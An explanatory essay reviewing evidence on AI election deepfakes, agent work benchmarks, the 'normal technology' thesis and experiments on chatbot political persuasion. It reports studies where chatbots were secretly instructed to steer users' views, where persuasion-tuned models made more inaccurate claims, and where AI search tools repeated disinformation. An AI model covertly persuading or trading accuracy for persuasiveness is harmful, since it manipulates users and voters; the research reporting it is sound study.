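For the other 39 cases, Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that making something similar without AI, such as by hiring a video editor or voice actor, would never have cost more than a few hundred dollars. A voice impersonator could have recorded the robocall in which a fake Joe Biden told people in New Hampshire not to vote. In India, someone simply cut the word "not" out of a speech by Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory.

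Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that people who already agree with a false story will accept a crude fake, while people who don't will reject even a polished one, so extra fakes mostly compete for the same audience. This fits the News Literacy Project's finding that crude fakes made without AI were seven times as common as AI-generated ones in the misinformation it tracked about the US election.

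Other researchers, including Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, also concluded that AI affected the 2024 elections less than people had feared. But these 78 cases are weak evidence for that conclusion because they include only those that somebody noticed. A fake that fooled everybody, or that circulated only in private messages, would be missing. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the database may have gaps, and note that another list, which began in September 2023, had 133 entries. One of WIRED's "AI" videos turned out to feature a hired actor. The study also did not measure whether any fake changed a vote, so its subtitle, "Political Misinformation Is Not an AI Problem", goes well beyond the data.

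The cost comparison has a different weakness, which is that the savings from AI matter most to people who want to produce propaganda in bulk. A few hundred dollars is cheap for one video, but a thousand different videos at $300 each would cost $300,000.

In *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) found people doing roughly that. They interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 elections, including fact-checkers, officials, influencers and political consultants. An Indian influencer said ChatGPT varied captions enough to stop fact-checkers from recognising a paid campaign. A consultant from northern India could now work anywhere in the country because his local staff used ChatGPT to translate for him.

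Daepp and colleagues agree that deceptive deepfakes were rarer than expected, but they reject Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation. A well-funded campaign can get around the difficulty of distribution by hiring influencers, buying posts from accounts with large audiences, or messaging voters on encrypted apps. Fear of prosecution and of losing their reputations restrained the Indian creators, so they often made their use of AI obvious.

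The two explanations predict different things. If political deepfakes are rare because people fear the law and disgrace, that fear will do little to restrain an anonymous group in another country. It also does little to restrain scammers and makers of sexual deepfakes, whose fakes have spread widely.

Interviews can't show whether any of this propaganda persuaded anyone. Daepp and colleagues interviewed creators only in India, and people may exaggerate their own caution. They also accept that distribution remains an obstacle for those who can't pay for it. Still, their interviews show that counting deepfakes misses a lot, such as a thousand slightly different captions that nobody would list as election fakes.

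### How a verdict goes out of date

Narayanan and Kapoor judged the pause letter by what models could do in March 2023. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a good later test of whether AI is "human-competitive at general tasks". The researchers gave AI agents real freelance projects, such as architectural designs, animations and data analysis, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the results. The index's 240 projects took human professionals a median of 11.5 hours each.

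In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of them. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 per cent, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). Anthropic has since released a stronger model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that during testing this model designed three working electronic devices from scratch and took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

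Narayanan and Kapoor were right about GPT-4. In October 2025, two and a half years after it had supposedly shown that AI was becoming competitive with humans, the best of the much newer agents could do only about one in forty of these projects, which supports their point about exams. But the signatories had written "becoming", and by July 2026 the best agent could do about one in six. Replacing some paid freelance work is no longer speculative, though replacing *all* jobs still is. A critic who repeats the 2023 verdict today without checking it is also making a capability claim that goes beyond the evidence.

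The post has held up better on where progress comes from. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that it was coming less from larger models than from connecting models to one another and to the outside world. Part of Fable 5's improvement came this way, from a separate agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction.

Other evidence from late 2026 is less favourable to the agents. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. *New Paper*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, argues that the industry lacks good ways to measure reliability, as opposed to capability. Fortune (2026) quotes their view that an agent which succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but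 "an unacceptable autonomous system". Narayanan also criticised shopping agents as unreliable, and a higher average score on freelance projects does not show that agents have overcome this problem.

### From snake oil to normal technology

Since the book, Narayanan and Kapoor have moved to an argument that depends less on what models can't do. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its large economic and social effects to take decades. After a better method is invented, companies must build products with it, and then people and organisations must change how they work, which is often the slowest step. In September 2025 they renamed their newsletter AI as Normal Technology and explained that they expected gradual effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". They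 wrote that people shouldn't adopt their view because a model disappoints or abandon it because of a breakthrough.

This protects their position from results like those of the Remote Labor Index but also makes it harder to test, and they admit that many readers find it "almost tautological". The position also changes what counts as exaggeration, because a critic can describe a model's abilities accurately and still be wrong to assume that society will change as fast as the model does. This applies Vinsel's old complaint to consequences instead of capabilities. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) come close to making the same accusation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, where they observe that some of the AI industry's strongest critics share its executives' belief that superintelligence will sweep aside every institution in its way.

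In his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said his and Kapoor's framework holds "unless and until" there is some break with the past, such as AI that improves itself by automating AI research. The 2025 essay barely mentioned this possibility. Kapoor and colleagues are now testing for it, and report that expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents produced in their first trials of open-ended research.

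Audrey Watters, a longtime critic of educational technology, rejects the label "normal." In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, Watters (2026) points out that it is rhetorically very different from "snake oil." That seems fair, since calling a product snake oil gives people a reason to refuse it, while calling it normal suggests that everyone will get used to it.

Vinsel, on the other hand, has taken up the phrase. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), published in his newsletter How to Think About Technology, he writes that we know AI tools are useful for historical research. He also thinks that people trust their own experience more than hype and stop using products that don't help them. If he is right, his 2021 complaint is somewhat weaker, because critics who exaggerate a product's powers can't do its seller much lasting good. The exception is technology that managers impose on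 other people, such as hiring software that job applicants can't opt out of.

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor still listed election manipulation among the AI risks that "have not materialized". They had also made a testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

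## The case that warnings about capability are justified, tested on AI persuasion

AI persuasion is a change in a person's attitude or behaviour caused by reading an AI system's output or talking to the system. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted limits to it. If they were wrong, some of the critics who warned about it were right, and the charge of criti-hype doesn't apply to them, because criti-hype depends on exaggeration.

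Critics also have a defence when the evidence is still missing, because AI improves quickly and laws take years. Nearly four years passed between the first draft of the European Union's AI Act and the start of its ban on emotion recognition at work. If critics wait for proof of a danger, a law may come long after the damage. That is a good reason to warn that chatbots may soon sway voters, but it doesn't support claiming that they already do.

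Small effects can matter if a system reaches enough people, as Facebook's voting reminders did. A chatbot company could change how its system responds to hundreds of millions of people by editing one set of instructions.

The charge of criti-hype is also convenient for the companies under criticism. LeCun (2023), then chief AI scientist at Meta, recommended Vinsel's essay as an "excellent paper" about work that magnifies "imagined dangers". Meta is one of the companies whose influence critics worry about, so critics have reason to ask for evidence behind the charge. Critics who think the technology works risk being accused of criti-hype, but they also risk being called ignorant if they think it doesn't. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* objects to the journalist Casey Newton's attack on AI sceptics, and complains that people call tech critics Luddites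 for challenging the industry's story.

### What ethicists have claimed

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the introduction to a special issue of a philosophy journal, Floridi (2024) calls AI's influence "hypersuasion" and describes it as a "pervasive ability to limit and shape individuals' capacity to make free and independent decisions". Floridi writes that in politics it "can sway public opinion and voting behavior by selectively presenting or withholding information", and can influence elections through deepfakes and campaigns aimed at narrow groups. Floridi cites no study in this passage. The passage is a fair test of the charge because it clearly asserts a capability.

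In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) states bluntly, "Generative AI enables automated, effective manipulation at scale." Yet the works Klenk cites for this mostly describe what AI *could* do, such as making email scams more convincing. Burtell and Woodside (2023) were more careful in *Artificial Influence*, writing that AI systems may in future form lasting relationships with users, which would make the systems more persuasive.

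Warnings like these can involve three claims: that chatbots can change minds, that they do it better than people, and that they change election results. The evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others.

### Chatbots can change minds

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues in three experiments with 76,977 participants. The most persuasive version moved opinion by about 16 points on a 100-point scale relative to a control group. In one experiment, roughly 40 per cent of the effect remained a month later.

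Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring the argument to the individual made much less difference, which counts against Floridi's emphasis on personalisation. The models were most persuasive when they gave people a lot of information. But the researchers checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims and found that the methods that made a model more persuasive also made it less accurate.

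Klenk argues that influence is manipulative when whoever exerts it doesn't care whether it gives people good reasons. A company that trained a chatbot to change minds and didn't mind the loss of accuracy would fit that description well. So there is now decent evidence for "effective manipulation", though these experiments don't establish the "at scale" part.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested persuasion about candidates as well as policies. They randomly assigned people to a short conversation with a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American election or the 2025 Canadian or Polish election. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that, among some 2,300 Americans, the chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points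 towards her on a 100-point scale, and the one supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the shift was about 10 points. Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

People can move along such a scale without changing their vote. Somebody whose liking for Harris rises from 10 to 14 out of 100 will still vote for Trump. As Nature Asia (2025) pointed out, participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effect would be the same in a real campaign.

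### Better than people, at least when typing

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) was an early comparison of AI with human persuaders. In the study, 820 people debated online against another person or GPT-4, and some opponents received personal information about the person they were debating. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that someone would agree more with their opponent afterwards were 81.7 per cent higher than in debates between two people. If a person had an even chance of moving towards a human opponent, this increase in odds would give them about a 64 per cent chance of moving towards GPT-4. Without the personal information, GPT-4's advantage was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

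This is weak support for Floridi on personalisation, because each condition had only 150 debates and the estimate is very imprecise (26 to 161 per cent). The far larger experiments of 2025 are better evidence on that point. Participants also gave their opinions straight after the debate, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) put newer models through a much harder test, against ordinary people, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a control group that chatted with an AI about something other than politics. AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points, the canvassers by 5.9 and ordinary people by 8.2.

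The most likely reason is speed. AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Making more factual claims was more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Canvassers who normally talk to people on their doorsteps were therefore at a disadvantage when they had to write, so the result does not show that AI beats people face to face.

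Most of the effect had faded by a follow-up five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

One of these experiments comes close to testing Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to canvassers gave about 7 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to AI gave about 21 pence more. Giving away money is against one's interest in a narrow sense, but giving a few pence to a children's charity is very different from handing one's savings to a fraudster. The prediction looks weaker than it did in 2025, but this experiment doesn't refute it.

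### What happens when nobody has to listen

In all these trials, the participants had agreed to talk with a persuader. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared that situation with something closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. Some participants later had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view of universal basic income, which shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points in the intended direction.

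Such a number shrinks outside an experiment because voters don't have to have the conversation. Suppose a city of 100,000 voters holds a referendum on basic income. If every voter had that conversation, and it worked as well as it did in the experiment, 21,000 of them would switch to yes. But *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes a Pew survey in which only 8 per cent of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. In this city, that would be 8,000 people. If one in ten of them brought up the referendum and stayed for the whole argument, 800 people would have the conversation and 168 would switch. The chatbot would be as persuasive as before, but its effect on the electorate would drop from 21 points to about 0.17.

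Even so, 168 people switching from no to yes would change the gap between the two sides by 336 votes, or 0.34 per cent, which is more than Biden's margin in Georgia in 2020. The critics' argument about small effects therefore holds, but only if all the other conditions are favourable. If two-thirds of the effect wore off before polling day, the gap would change by only 112 votes, and a rival chatbot arguing the other way could cancel that. Most voters also have firmer opinions about presidential candidates than about basic income, so fewer might switch.

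A company might try to get round the problem by making its chatbot raise the subject itself, which Velez and colleagues also tested. For eight weeks, another group used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their view of basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Support moved by 1 point in the intended direction (95 per cent confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). A broader and more precise measure of attitudes did detect an effect, but it was about a tenth as large as the effect of the single open conversation.

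The researchers had picked basic income because it fits easily into conversations about jobs and money, and participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week. Yet after five weeks only a third of them had come across the subject, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. By the end, 40 per cent had still never seen it mentioned. Those who had seen it typically got about 54 words on it per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

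Part of the tenfold difference comes from timing, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, before it could fade. Among participants who had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the secret instructions had almost three times their average effect. These participants may have differed from the others in other ways, and the effect on them was still less than a third of the open conversation's.

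This is the best evidence so far against the idea that chatbot companies could easily steer a population in secret. If chatbots had a "pervasive ability" to shape people's decisions, they should have moved people by more than a point on a policy that few Americans have thought much about. But a determined company could do more than Velez and colleagues, who changed only the chatbot's instructions. The 2025 experiments found that special training could make a model much more persuasive.

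They also think the risk of losing customers would deter a company, but it is not much of a deterrent. Participants with the secretly persuasive chatbot were slightly more likely to feel that it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. However, they trusted it about as much as the other participants trusted theirs, and their use of it did not clearly drop.

The experiment is only a weak test of Burtell and Woodside's warning about lasting relationships, because four weeks of planning trips and checking facts with a chatbot is a short relationship. Participants' trust in the chatbot rose slightly during the first four weeks, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5. People who trusted it seemed to change their views more than people who didn't, but the difference could have been due to chance.

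### The evidence from elections

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reviewed the 2024 elections and concluded that generative AI did not have the large effects people had predicted and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. The study of 78 election deepfakes had suggested the same.

*Consequences of a skewed discourse around generative AI and elections* (2025) also argues that alarm can itself do harm. People who keep hearing that AI is corrupting elections may lose trust in elections and in reliable news, and may pay less attention to politicians who mislead the public without AI. This is plausible, and the loss of trust seems more serious, since a losing candidate's supporters could cite AI interference to reject the result. But the harm depends on the content of the warning. It is accurate to tell voters that chatbots argue well and sometimes use false claims,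 and the experiments on AI literacy suggest that brief warnings of roughly that kind help people resist persuasion.

The "yet" in their title also matters, because the elections they reviewed came before most of the trials described here, and people have since started using better models. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon still thinks AI is far from deciding elections, but warns that it could steadily erode trust in institutions. That kind of harm would be slow to appear in surveys and vote counts.

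The American midterms of November 2026 provide newer evidence, though mostly about the use of AI rather than its effect on votes. According to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), the Wesleyan Media Project had identified 220 AI-generated political advertisements by October, worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 for the 2024 elections. That is a large increase in use, but campaigns would have bought many of these advertisements without AI, and their cost doesn't show whether they worked.

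Few people seem to have asked chatbots whom to vote for. Bode and Groome report research in which users asked for political facts, such as the date of an election, much more often than for judgements. But people also encounter AI without choosing to talk to it. In a survey that Xinhua cites, about two in five voters had received election details through an AI search summary. The 8 per cent in the Pew survey is therefore a poor guide to how many people AI reaches, though a summary of a few lines is very different from a persuasive conversation.

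A case from Texas shows how those summaries could do damage. On 20 October, the day after early voting began, someone posted a fake video that accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that the video had links to Russia and that AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its falsehoods. A voter who distrusted the video might have believed the same story from a search engine. This is closer to Doctorow's worry about dominant search engines giving wrong answers than to Floridi's hypersuasion, because it requires no skill at persuasion.

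Foreign propagandists have had mixed results with ChatGPT. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes two operations that OpenAI reported in October. The Russians ran a sham research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently didn't know whom they worked for. They used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, and some of the resulting stories spread widely enough that officials denied them. The Iranians invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen publications, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. Their AI-written comments on social media got few likes, views or replies.

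OpenAI thought both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. OpenAI has an interest in playing down ChatGPT's part, but the details of the operations support its assessment. The Iranians reached their readers through the real publications, while the automated comments reached almost nobody. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that lies are easy to write but hard to spread.

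But AI may have helped with the spreading too. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes the influence researcher Darren Linvill as saying that the Iranians' articles read as authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish them. The operators mostly wrote to ChatGPT in Persian and used it to improve their articles and their pitches to editors. Fluent English may have got the articles past those editors. This evidence doesn't show how many readers changed their minds.

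Campaigns may be better placed to use what the trials found, because their chatbots can argue openly, as those in the trials did, and don't have to wait for the voter to bring up politics. But the typical conversation in Hackenburg and colleagues' trials lasted 14 minutes, and a voter who gets an unwanted text message from a campaign can ignore it. Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, warns that campaign chatbots may give voters false information or make promises the candidate never approved.
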